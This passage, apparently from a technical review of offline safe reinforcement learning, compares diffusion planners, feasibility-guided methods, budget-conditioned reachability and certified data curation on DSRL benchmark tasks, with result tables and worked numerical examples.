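The swapped version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks. This supports the chosen division, although five tasks are a small sample. The swapped planner may also have lost the protection of relabelling, which works through the reward predictor, so the cost predictor may not account for the whole difference. In another test, removing the cost condition from SDGD led to violations, and removing the reward gradient lowered the reward.

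### Eight methods at a limit of 10

Chen and colleagues compared SDGD with seven other methods on all 38 DSRL tasks, averaging each result over three random seeds with 20 episodes per seed. Among these methods, CAPS adapts to a cost limit by switching between several trained policies, and CCAC feeds the limit to both its policy and the networks that estimate future reward and cost.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 38 | Mean reward | Mean normalized cost |
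|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| FISOR | 27 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| CAPS | 21 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| CCAC | 20 | 0.18 | 5.38 |
| CDT | 16 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| TREBI | 15 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| CPQ | 14 | 0.20 | 7.54 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.46 | 6.72 |

The counts seem to contain some small errors, but SDGD's lead is too large for them to erase. In the paper's individual results, TREBI is within the limit on 14 tasks and CPQ on 17. SDGD exceeded the limit only on two circling tasks, with a cost of 2.74 for the point robot and 4.56 for the drone.

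Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion passed seven tasks narrowly, with normalized costs between 0.90 and 0.98. If each violation has a cost of 1, a value of 0.98 corresponds to 588 violations over 60 episodes, and 13 more would have made the method fail.

The comparison leaves out BC-Safe, the simple filter that met the benchmark's own standard on 31 tasks, and B2R, which met it on 35. Without them, the comparison can't show whether SDGD improves on planners that learn only from safe recordings.

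### Why scores for the same method disagree

The benchmark's protocol is more lenient. Liu and colleagues average each method's normalized cost over three limits per task, most of them above 10. A SafetyGymnasium policy with a constant cost of 14 has a normalized cost of 0.41 under that protocol and 1.40 at a fixed limit of 10.

On CarPush1, where a robot car pushes an object to a goal, CDT's normalized cost is 0.40 in the original benchmark and 2.12 in the new comparison. If CDT had incurred the same cost at all three original limits, 0.40 would correspond to a cost of about 14 per episode, while 2.12 at a limit of 10 corresponds to about 21. The change of protocol therefore explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from different training runs, or from chance in a task with random layouts.

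Reported scores also differ between papers when the limit is the same. FISOR is a diffusion method that aims for no violations. At a limit of 10, its cost on CarPush1 was 0.28 in its original paper, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, and 1.75 in the new comparison. Its cost on CarGoal1 rose from 0.83 to 1.31, and CDT's cost on the four-legged robot's velocity task rose from 0.91 to 3.08.

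CDT, TREBI, CPQ and COptiDICE have the same scores in both papers on six robot-car tasks. Chen and colleagues apparently reused some published scores and obtained others from new runs. Small differences between methods in such a table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Safety with little reward

By the paper's count, SDGD had the highest reward among the methods within the limit on 21 tasks, but the highest reward can still be low. Its average normalized reward was 0.33. On the four button-pressing tasks, it scored −0.05, −0.04, 0.02 and 0.05, so the robots stayed within the limit but achieved almost nothing. Other methods that met the limit did slightly better on three of these tasks, but none scored more than 0.08. At the benchmark's looser limits, B2R scored 0.19 and 0.16 on the two button tasks for the point robot. The data may contain few examples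 of pressing buttons at a cost of 10 or less.

On other tasks, some methods earned more reward than SDGD while staying within the cost limit. On the two-legged walker's velocity task, SDGD earned a reward of 0.09 with a cost of 0.98, while CAPS earned 0.80 with a cost of 0.01. On medium roads, SDGD's reward was 0.17 or 0.18 at all three traffic levels, well below its 0.43 to 0.45 on hard roads, while FISOR earned between 0.39 and 0.59 on medium roads within the limit. COptiDICE has the highest average reward in the table but was safe on only two tasks, so a high average reward doesn't prove that a method is better.

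### Changing limits and planning speed

One trained SDGD model can be run with different cost limits. Chen and colleagues tested limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. The model's cost stayed below each limit, and its reward increased as the limit rose. Most of the other methods either exceeded the tighter limits or were too cautious under the looser ones.

In another test, the limit rose during an episode from 1 to 3 and then to 10. SDGD kept its cost below the current limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. Raising the limit is easier to handle than suddenly cutting it, because a planner that reacts slowly to a higher limit loses only reward. After a sudden cut, the agent might already be in a position from which every recorded continuation would exceed the new limit.

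SDGD makes 2.1 decisions a second on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, compared with 1.1 for TREBI. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions takes about eight minutes. A car at a motorway speed of 30 metres a second would travel about 14 metres between decisions. Chen and colleagues list faster sampling and real-world tests as future work.

### The Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner

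A year before SDGD, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner (TCDP) in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*. Like SDGD, TCDP uses classifier-free guidance to keep the total cost at or below a limit, and a reward predictor's gradient to raise the reward. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also attribute TREBI's weak results to inaccurate guidance from a predictor trained on noisy data, as the SDGD paper does.

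TCDP relabels cost-to-go and adds the relabelled trajectories to the training data so that one model can handle different cost limits. SDGD's relabelling changes only the reward targets. TCDP rescales rewards by quantile normalization, which compares each trajectory's reward with those of others under the same limit. In the six-trajectory example, B has the highest reward at a limit of 2 but the third highest at a limit of 6. Dangerous trajectories with high rewards therefore don't lower the best safe trajectory's rescaled reward under a strict limit.

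This also removes some tuning. Zhang and colleagues use the same reward-guidance strength at every cost limit, whereas a CDT user has to find a suitable reward target for each. They report that TCDP earns more reward than the other methods while meeting the limits on most DSRL tasks, with the clearest gains in driving. But their three-page paper contains no scores, and the 2026 comparison doesn't include TCDP, so there is no evidence yet on which planner better balances reward and cost.

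## FISOR, with states labelled by whether violation is avoidable

FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL) labels each state by whether the agent can still avoid a violation, whereas TREBI and SDGD work with the total cost of a trajectory. Zheng, Li and colleagues introduced FISOR in 2024 in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They aim to meet the strictest safety requirement, no violation at any state.

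Recorded costs don't label states by whether a violation is avoidable. Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 metres a second, with no room to steer away, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres a second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop. When it is 20 metres from the wall, its cost is still 0 because it hasn't hit anything, but it will crash whatever the driver does. FISOR infers these labels from the costs and the recorded transitions between states, so nobody has to annotate the data again.

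### The feasible value

The label comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory concerned with the states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely. Let h(s) be a measure of violation that is positive if state s breaks the safety rule and zero or negative otherwise. The feasible value of s is

V(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(s_t),

where the agent starts at s and follows π. This is the worst future violation under the policy that keeps the worst violation as small as possible. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy avoids every violation, and the state is feasible. If V(s) is positive, every policy leads to a violation, and the state is infeasible. Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a.

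DSRL has no such measure, so Zheng and colleagues build one from the costs. They set h to −1 where the cost is 0 and to 25 where it is positive. In their own toy navigation task, h depended on the distance to the nearest hazard, so it also measured how close the robot was to a violation. The benchmark version has only two levels, and any values between −1 and 25 come from discounting.

FISOR estimates the feasible value by repeating the update

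Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}, with V(s′) = min over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and γ is 0.99. An ordinary cost estimate adds up future costs, while the maximum here keeps only the worst one. The discount factor ensures that the updates converge, and the result approaches the true feasible value as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the car can be in three states. When it is approaching the wall from 40 metres away, the driver can brake or accelerate. Braking ends the episode safely with a value of −1. Accelerating brings the car too close to stop, and every action from there ends in a crash.

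| State | Cost | h | Q of each action | V | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Infeasible |
| Too close | 0 | −1 | 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74 | 24.74 | Infeasible |
| Approaching | 0 | −1 | Brake: −1. Accelerate: 24.48 | −1 | Feasible |

The last two states have the same cost but different labels. Discounting lowers V as the violation gets further away. If a violation is certain n steps from now, the update gives V = 26 × 0.99ⁿ − 1, which is negative once n exceeds 324. A state more than 324 steps before an unavoidable violation would therefore count as feasible, although braking or swerving rarely takes that many steps.

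### Estimates from recorded actions only

Taking the minimum over actions is unreliable offline, because the network has no data to support its estimates for unrecorded actions. If one of those estimates is too low, the minimum selects it and makes the state look safe.

FISOR uses reversed expectile regression to fit V(s) to the Q-values of only the recorded actions. The squared error has a weight of 0.9 when V(s) is above a recorded action's value and 0.1 when it is below, which pulls V(s) towards the value of the safest recorded action. With equal weights, V(s) would be the average of the recorded actions' values, and as the larger weight approaches 1, V(s) approaches their minimum.

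At 0.9 the result can still be far from the minimum. Suppose half the recorded drivers in the approaching state braked and half accelerated. The best fit then satisfies

0.9 × (V + 1) = 0.1 × (24.48 − V),

so V is about 1.55, and the state counts as infeasible although braking is safe. With these numbers, at least 73 per cent of the recorded drivers must have braked for the state to count as feasible. Raising the larger weight to 0.99 would lower that share to 20 per cent. The label therefore depends on how often the recorded drivers acted safely, as well as on whether safety was possible. In their toy task, Zheng and colleagues also found that a lower weight shrinks the feasible region, and they accept this because the mistake is on the side of caution.

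Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the labels' accuracy using a simulated car with constant speed and limited steering near a round obstacle. This problem is simple enough to compute the true boundary between safe and unsafe states numerically. FISOR marked 5.52 per cent of the safe states as unsafe and none of the unsafe states as safe. Wang and Zhang note that zero isn't exactly the right threshold for FISOR's value. But discounting alone can't explain these errors, because an exact version of the update never gives a positive value to a state with a safe future, so the expectile is a more likely cause.

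Their own method, MoViL, replaces the single value with a series of yes-or-no labels for whether an agent starting from a state can stay safe for one step, two steps and so on. It marked only 0.62 per cent of the safe states as unsafe. It also marked 0.42 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### Seeking reward or reducing violation

The labels decide what the policy learns from each recorded action. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Write A_r for the advantage in reward, which FISOR estimates with a separate pair of networks, and A_h for the advantage in violation, where lower is better. Each recorded action gets the weight

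- exp(3 A_r) if the state is feasible and Q(s, a) ≤ 0,
- 0 if the state is feasible and Q(s, a) > 0,
- exp(−5 A_h) if the state is infeasible.

In a feasible state, a safe action with a reward advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with an advantage of zero, and an action that makes a violation unavoidable doesn't count. In an infeasible state, reward doesn't affect how much an action counts.

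The policy is a diffusion model that generates one action at a time. During training, FISOR multiplies the squared error of each noise prediction by the recorded action's weight. Zheng and colleagues prove that an ideal network trained this way samples exactly from the weighted distribution of recorded actions. FISOR therefore needs neither a predictor for partly denoised plans, which TREBI relies on, nor the explicit constraints that some other planners impose during sampling. To act, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest Q(s, a).

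FISOR doesn't take a cost limit as input, so a user can't set it to allow ten minor violations in exchange for a higher reward.

The two-level measure also limits what the policy can learn in infeasible states. The worst future violation is 25 whether the agent spends one step in a hazard zone or a hundred. When a violation is unavoidable but has not yet begun, discounting makes a later violation score slightly better than an earlier one, so the policy learns to postpone it. Once a violation has begun, the update gives every action a value of 25, so all the weights are equal and the policy imitates the recordings.

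### Results on 26 tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other simulators. Each result is an average over three random seeds, with 20 episodes per seed.

| Simulator | Tasks | Reward, FISOR | Cost, FISOR | Reward, CDT | Cost, CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 9 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 4.31 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 2.09 |
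| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.45 |

FISOR met the limit on all 26 tasks. CDT met it on eight, and none of the other five methods in the comparison met it on every task. FISOR was safe partly because it did little. For the swimming robot, for example, its normalized cost was zero but its reward was −0.04.

Meeting these limits is a much weaker result than avoiding all violations. FISOR's cost rounded to zero on only seven tasks, and on the harder of the two tasks where a robot car pushes an object, it averaged about nine violations per episode. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to limited data and coverage. Training can restrict the policy only at recorded states, but the policy may reach others. DSRL's scores measure only average episode cost, so they can't show whether the state labels are right.

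In the first of three ablations, Zheng and colleagues replaced the feasible value with an ordinary estimate of total future cost on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. The average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the agent exceeded the cost limit on two tasks. Their explanation is that costs are never negative, so a state counts as safe only if its estimated cost is exactly zero, and small network errors make large safe areas look unsafe. The feasible value of a safe state can be as low as −1, which leaves room for error.

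The other two ablations used six robot-car tasks with a limit of 10. One gave every action in an infeasible state a weight of zero, and the other replaced the diffusion model with a single normal distribution over actions. The table shows normalized costs.

| Task | FISOR | Zero weight in infeasible states | Without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
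| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

Each change pushed five of the six tasks over the limit. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the policy needs to learn to recover in infeasible states. But a weight of zero removes every example from those states, so the test doesn't show how much the weights themselves help. Plain imitation in infeasible states would be a fairer comparison.

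### Why later tests found violations

When Chen and colleagues retested FISOR at a limit of 10, it met the limit on only 27 of 38 tasks. Most of the difference from the original paper's results comes from the choice of tasks, since that paper left out 12 of the 38, and nine of the 11 failures are among those 12. The four worst are SafetyGymnasium's circling tasks, where FISOR's cost per episode was between 83 and 160.

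A stricter limit can't be the reason, because the retest used the original limit for SafetyGymnasium and a looser one for the other simulators. The two remaining failures are CarGoal1 and CarPush1, where the reported costs differ even at the same limit.

FISOR doesn't take a limit as an input, so its actual cost should be the same under any protocol, and papers that use different limits can be compared. On easy roads with dense traffic, multiplying the normalized costs by the limits gives about 1.3 violations per episode in the original paper, 8.6 in Chen and colleagues' retest and 12.6 in Wang and Zhang's. Only the last exceeds a limit of 10, but the reported costs differ almost tenfold. Wang and Zhang tested FISOR on 17 BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive tasks, and it met the limit on the other 16. The original claim therefore holds up fairly well on the original tasks, but not on the benchmark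 as a whole.

### How an error in the boundary reaches the policy

An error in one label spreads to others. Each update uses the value of the next state, so if the network wrongly marks a state as feasible, the actions leading to it also look safe. The policy then optimizes for reward along a path that leads to a violation.

The opposite error is usually milder. In the example where half the drivers braked, the approaching state wrongly counts as infeasible. Braking still has a much lower violation value than accelerating, so FISOR gives it the maximum weight of 150 and gives accelerating almost none. The policy still brakes, but if the data contained several safe actions, it would no longer favour the most rewarding one.

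Near the boundary, a small error in an estimate, such as 0.1 instead of −0.1, can switch the policy's objective from seeking reward to reducing violation. Choosing the lowest of 16 estimates also favours actions whose danger the network has underestimated.

The exponential weights magnify errors further. Underestimating A_h by 0.5 multiplies an action's weight by about 12. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* proves that, for normally distributed errors, the variance of such a weighted update grows exponentially with the variance of the error. FISOR caps the weights to prevent extreme values, but all actions whose weights exceed a cap then count equally, even if their estimates differ widely.

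FOCAL, the method that paper introduces, uses the same −1 and 25 but drops the exponential weights. It moves each generated action directly towards higher estimated reward in feasible states and towards lower estimated violation in infeasible ones, while keeping it close to the recorded action. The variance of its update grows only linearly with the variance of the error. FOCAL also discards recordings whose labels contradict each other, such as an action marked safe in a state marked infeasible.

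On two tasks, a version of FOCAL with exponential weights exceeded the limit several times during training, while the standard version stayed below it. FOCAL met FISOR's original limits on all 26 tasks tested, but these did not include the SafetyGymnasium circling tasks, where FISOR did worst. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

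A feasibility label allows no violations, but many applications can tolerate some. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends the idea to limits on total cost. It replaces the worst future violation with V_C(s), the lowest expected total of discounted future costs that any policy can achieve from state s. Q_C(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a. With an allowance δ, a state is safe if V_C(s) ≤ δ, and an action is safe if Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ. For example, a state with V_C = 3 is safe with an allowance of 5 but not with an allowance of 2.

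The agent has to update the allowance as it acts. In an environment where every action has a fixed outcome, it can use TREBI's rule, which subtracts each cost and divides by γ. If outcomes are random, this rule can leave the agent in a state where no action is safe. Brahmanage and Kumar instead use

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ.

Suppose δ is 4 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. An action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a good state, where V_C is 0, or a bad state, where V_C is 4. Q_C is 1 + 2 = 3, so the action is safe. Subtracting the cost from δ leaves an allowance of 3 in either state, which is too little in the bad one. The new rule adds the spare allowance of 4 − 3 = 1 to the next state's V_C, giving 1 in the good state and 5 in the bad one. The average is still 3, so the expected total cost is at most 4. But an agent that reaches the bad state may incur a total cost of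 6.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted to safe actions meets the limit on average, if the values are exact and the limit is achievable. FISOR's requirement is stricter because it allows no violations.

BCRL first estimates V_C and Q_C without using rewards. It then pairs each recorded step with a random allowance of at least Q_C(s, a) and trains a policy to maximize reward given the state and the allowance. Actions with high Q_C therefore remain in the data as examples of what to do with a large allowance. The policy needs no generative model, and a user can change the limit without retraining.

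BCRL met the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks under the benchmark's own protocol, compared with 35 for B2R. Its average reward was slightly lower than B2R's, at 0.38 versus 0.42 in SafetyGymnasium, 0.58 versus 0.62 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.69 versus 0.72 in MetaDrive, but B2R's main results need a separate model for each limit. BCRL met the limit only narrowly on some tasks, such as the swimming robot, where its normalized cost was 0.99. Brahmanage and Kumar also used the rule for random outcomes in the robot tasks and TREBI's rule in the driving tasks, so a user would have to know which suits a new environment. On easy roads with sparse traffic, BCRL's reward was 0.70 with TREBI's rule and 0.38 with the rule for random outcomes.

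BCRL still depends on an offline estimate of cost, Q_C, and if this estimate is too low, unsafe actions pass the test. But Q_C estimates cost under the most cautious behaviour the data support, so it doesn't have to track a policy that keeps changing as it is optimised for reward.

### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on about two years of ship-tracking records from the crowded Singapore Strait. The simulated ship earned a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and incurred a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. They tested it in the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with 100 episodes for each of three random seeds. The last column shows the average distance from the human captain's route.

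| Route chosen by | Close encounters | Reached destination | Distance from captain's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

LSPC learns a compressed set of safe actions. Like CAPS and CCAC, it had fewer close encounters than BCRL but reached the destination less often. CCAC never reached it, and averaged 21 metres a second, nearly five times the captains' average.

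BCRL's ship had somewhat fewer close encounters than the captains but failed to arrive in 12 per cent of episodes. The other vessels replayed their recorded routes, so they couldn't react to the simulated ship. A real captain nearby might have turned away and prevented some of these encounters, or turned into the ship's path and caused new ones.

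## Certified safety curation, with comparisons and one-bit labels

The planners in the last four sections learn from a cost on every step. A person who can't write down a cost function may still be able to say which of two short clips looks safer, or whether a whole episode went over its cost limit. In September 2026, Haroon and Fleming presented certified safety curation, a method that uses these two weaker kinds of judgement. It ranks the recorded trajectories using 1,000 comparisons per task, then uses 200 one-bit labels to decide how many of the top-ranked ones to keep. It then trains a policy on those trajectories by behaviour cloning. If the 200 labels support it, the method also issues a certificate that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories exceed the cost limit.

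### Ranking trajectories from comparisons

Each comparison covers two clips of 30 steps and records which one is safer. A network gives every state s a safety value V(s), and training fits these values to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(clip 1 is safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of V over the two clips. If the sums are 5 and 3, the model gives clip 1 an 88 per cent chance of being the safer one.

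The comparisons constrain only these sums. If two states always appear in the same clips, training can't determine which of them is dangerous, so the value of a single state is unreliable. Haroon and Fleming therefore score a trajectory by its average V over all its states, which cancels much of the error.

The values picked the safer clip in 80 to 100 per cent of new pairs of clips, depending on the task. These pairs were fairly easy because Haroon and Fleming took the clips from the quarter of episodes with the lowest total costs and the quarter with the highest. They chose the training pairs the same way. A user without a cost function would need another way to find such contrasting episodes.

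### Testing the selection

The program draws 200 trajectories at random, and a labeller says whether each one exceeded the cost limit. The program then tests the top 15 per cent of the ranking. If that selection passes, it tests the top 20 per cent, then the top 25 per cent, and so on up to 70 per cent. It stops at the first failure and keeps the largest selection that passed.

Suppose a selection has N trajectories, m of them have labels, and k of those m exceeded the limit. The test assumes that slightly more than a share α of the selection is unsafe and calculates

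p = P(at most k of the m labelled trajectories are unsafe).

The selection passes if p is at most δ. Haroon and Fleming set α to 25 per cent and δ to 10 per cent. The labelled trajectories are a random draw without replacement from a finite set, so k follows a hypergeometric distribution and the test is exact.

About 15 per cent of the 200 labels, or 30, should fall in the first selection. For 30 labels, the binomial distribution, which treats the draws as independent, is a good approximation.

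| Unsafe trajectories among the 30 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 30 | 7% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Chance of so few if 25% are unsafe | 1.1% | 3.7% | 9.8% | 20.3% | 34.8% |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The test therefore allows at most four unsafe trajectories among the 30, so the unsafe rate in the labelled sample can be only about half the rate that the certificate allows. As a result, many good selections fail. Under the same approximation, a selection passes 82 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of its trajectories are unsafe, 52 per cent of the time if 15 per cent are, and 26 per cent of the time if 20 per cent are.

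More labels reduce the number of unnecessary failures. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot must reach a goal, the cleanest selection is about 12 per cent unsafe, and 200 labels produce a certificate in about 65 per cent of random draws. Haroon and Fleming calculate that 360 labels would raise this to 90 per cent.

If even the top 15 per cent fails, the program still returns a selection but reports it as uncertified. To choose the size, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the share of all trajectories that are safe, and keeps that share from the top of the ranking. If 60 of the 200 labelled trajectories are safe, for example, it keeps about the top 26 per cent.

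### How often certificates are wrong

Haroon and Fleming prove that the program has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25 per cent unsafe. Running several tests doesn't raise this chance, because the program tests the selections in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. To issue a wrong certificate, it must wrongly pass the first selection that is over the 25 per cent limit, which has at most a 10 per cent chance of happening. The proof holds even if the ranking is poor, though the program then usually refuses to issue a certificate.

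The 10 per cent is a share of all draws of 200 labels, including those that end in a refusal. The share of certificates that are wrong can be much higher. Haroon and Fleming measured both shares by repeating the draw 2,000 times for each of three trained rankings.

| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker velocity | 49% | 0% |
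| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |

On PointGoal2, every selection the program could test was more than 25 per cent unsafe, so each of its rare certificates came from a lucky sample. A user who draws only one sample can't directly see how often draws give a certificate or how often certificates are wrong, but can estimate the first rate from the labels. Dividing 10 per cent by that rate gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are wrong. If half of all draws give a certificate, at most 20 per cent of certificates are wrong, but if only a tenth do, all of them could be. On tasks where certificates are rare, the estimated rate is too high, which makes the limit too low where users most need it.

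### Twelve safe policies and four certificates

The main experiment covers 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks from DSRL and uses five random seeds. The cost limit is 20 for velocity tasks and 25 for navigation tasks. Certified safety curation met the limit on the same 12 tasks as BC-Safe, which needs a label on every trajectory. BC-Safe earned more reward on most tasks, for example 10.4 compared with 7.2 on PointGoal1. The largest exception was the one-legged hopper, where BC-Safe earned 365 and certified safety curation earned 998.

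The program issued certificates on only four tasks: half-cheetah velocity, walker velocity, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The other eight safe policies came from uncertified selections. Certificates depend on which labels are drawn, so a different sample of 200 could easily have produced a different list.

Haroon and Fleming also cloned data that they had selected in other ways, which helps to separate the effect of each kind of label.

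| Data used for cloning | Tasks within the limit, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Trajectories with the highest reward | 0 |
| Random trajectories | 1 |
| All safe clips, from full labels | 2 |
| Trajectories with the lowest reward | 8 |
| Trajectories picked by a classifier trained on 200 one-bit labels | 11 |
| Trajectories picked by a model trained on the exact costs of the same 200 | 12 |
| Trajectories picked with comparisons and 200 one-bit labels | 12 |
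| All safe trajectories, from full labels (BC-Safe) | 12 |

The method with comparisons was safe on only one more task than a classifier trained on the 200 one-bit labels alone, and the classifier's count varied between 11 and 13 as the number of labels changed. The stronger argument for comparisons is that they leave all 200 labels for the test, since labels used to train a classifier can't also be used to test its choices. But a user could split the labels. With 100 for training and 100 for testing, the classifier was as safe as the method with comparisons and received certificates in 9 per cent of runs, compared with 11 per cent. If a labeller can judge whole episodes, the comparisons may not be worth collecting.

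Exact cost labels were hardly more useful than one-bit labels. Haroon and Fleming explain that safety in these tasks depends on a few simple features of the state, which even a small classifier can find. In a velocity task, for example, the network's safety value usually responds most strongly to the speed that defines the violation. Tasks whose safety rules depend on context may need more detailed labels.

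The largest difference in the table comes from the length of the recordings that each label selects. A clip with no violations can still lead directly into one, and cloning safe clips met the limit on two tasks, while cloning safe trajectories met it on 12. Both methods used complete labels.

### Why weighting single steps fails

Weighting every step by its safety is the most detailed form of selection, but it left two running robots far over the cost limit of 20, even with exact step costs. Weights based on the exact discounted cost-to-go, which also counts later violations, did no better on the same robots, with costs of 297 and 251. Haroon and Fleming also applied the weighting to BC-Safe policies, and five of the seven that had met the limit no longer did.

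They use a simple corridor to show how this can happen. At each step, an agent takes either a safe or a risky action, and a single risky action breaks the limit. A fifth of the recordings come from an expert who always acts safely. In the rest, each action is safe with a probability of 70 per cent. The share of safe actions at every step is therefore

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%.

The agent's state shows only its position in the corridor, so a cloned policy can't tell whether it is following the expert. It acts safely 76 per cent of the time at each step, and has only a 6 per cent chance of getting through ten steps without a risky action. If safe actions count 20 times as much as risky ones in training, the share rises to

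(0.76 × 20) / (0.76 × 20 + 0.24) = 98.4%.

The chance of getting through 100 steps is then 21 per cent, and for 1,000 steps it is almost zero. Cloning only trajectories without a risky action gives a policy that is always safe, because every action in them is safe.

The corridor exaggerates the problem because it allows no violations. Over 1,000 steps, the weighted policy would take about 16 risky actions, which is within the benchmark's average limit of 20. Real states also contain some information about earlier actions, such as the robot's current speed. On PointGoal1, more extreme weights lowered the cost to 16.4, with a reward of 10.8, while cloning selected trajectories gave a cost of 8.8 and a reward of 7.5. On CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, no weighting that Haroon and Fleming tried met the limit.

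### Retraining the Constrained Decision Transformer

A certificate describes a dataset, so a user can train any offline method on the selected trajectories. Haroon and Fleming tested this with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which had exceeded the limit on the goal and button tasks at every cost target. For each of the four tasks with certificates, they trained CDT on the three selections that certificates most often covered, using three random seeds for each selection. All 36 runs met the limit, even though three of the 12 selections were more than 25 per cent unsafe. The table shows average costs and rewards for one selection per task, with the plain clone for comparison.

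| Task | Limit | Cost, CDT on all data | Cost, CDT on selection | Cost, clone | Reward, CDT on all data | Reward, CDT on selection | Reward, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah velocity | 20 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2,756 | 2,048 | 2,104 |
| Walker velocity | 20 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2,712 | 2,686 | 2,652 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 26.1 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.8 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

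CDT was already safe on the two velocity tasks, so the selection turned it from unsafe to safe only on the other two, which account for 18 of the 36 runs. On those two, CDT lost most of its reward and earned less than the plain clone. The experiment shows that CDT's violations on those tasks depended on the unsafe recordings, but it gives no reason to prefer CDT to cloning once those recordings are gone.

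CDT's relabelling of impossible requests needs recordings with a wide range of costs, so Haroon and Fleming had to turn it off for the selected data. Turning it off can't explain the improvement, because doing the same on the full data made CDT's costs on the two goal tasks even higher.

A looser certificate protected CDT less well. With α at 40 per cent, CDT met the limit on 14 of 24 selections, while the plain clone met it on 22. Cloning averages over the data, so a minority of unsafe episodes has limited influence. But a user of CDT requests a high reward, and the high-reward episodes that remain are often the unsafe ones.

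Selection also can't remove violations that the data didn't cause. In car running, cloning all the recordings is safe. But CDT retrained on a certified selection that was 5 per cent unsafe still exceeded the limit with one of three seeds.

### Clean data and unsafe policies

The certificate limits the share of unsafe trajectories in the training data, not the cost of the policy trained on that data. For the swimming robot, 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below 25 per cent, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. This selection had no certificate because 200 labels were too few to support one, though a certificate would not have changed the data or the policy.

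The amount of data may have been the problem. A larger selection from the same ranking gave a cost of 14.6. BC-Safe, whose training data contained no unsafe trajectories, had a cost of 36.8. Results for the swimmer also varied widely between random seeds, so these averages are imprecise.

Across 235 pairs of selections and cloned policies, the unsafe share explained 41 per cent of the variation in cost within tasks. Cleaner data therefore tends to give safer policies, but other factors also matter a lot. Even low-cost data can produce a high-cost policy. The half-cheetah trajectories with the lowest rewards had an average cost of 40, about a third of the average for all the recordings, but a policy cloned from them had a cost of 109.

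A clean selection may also contain too little useful behaviour. Haroon and Fleming applied the method with unchanged settings to five BulletSafetyGym tasks, and it met the limit of 10 on all of them. In drone running, however, using the selected data instead of all the data reduced the reward from 383 to 42, and the method gives the user no warning of such a drop.

Certification allows stronger statements about a policy's safety, but it requires running the policy, which offline learning is meant to avoid. Haroon and Fleming ran each finished policy for 2,000 episodes and could show that its average cost was within the limit for all five seeds on ten of the 15 tasks. They also used the 100 episodes per policy from the main experiment to put an upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit, pooled across tasks. This bound was 22 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for cloning everything.

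### Learning from bad examples

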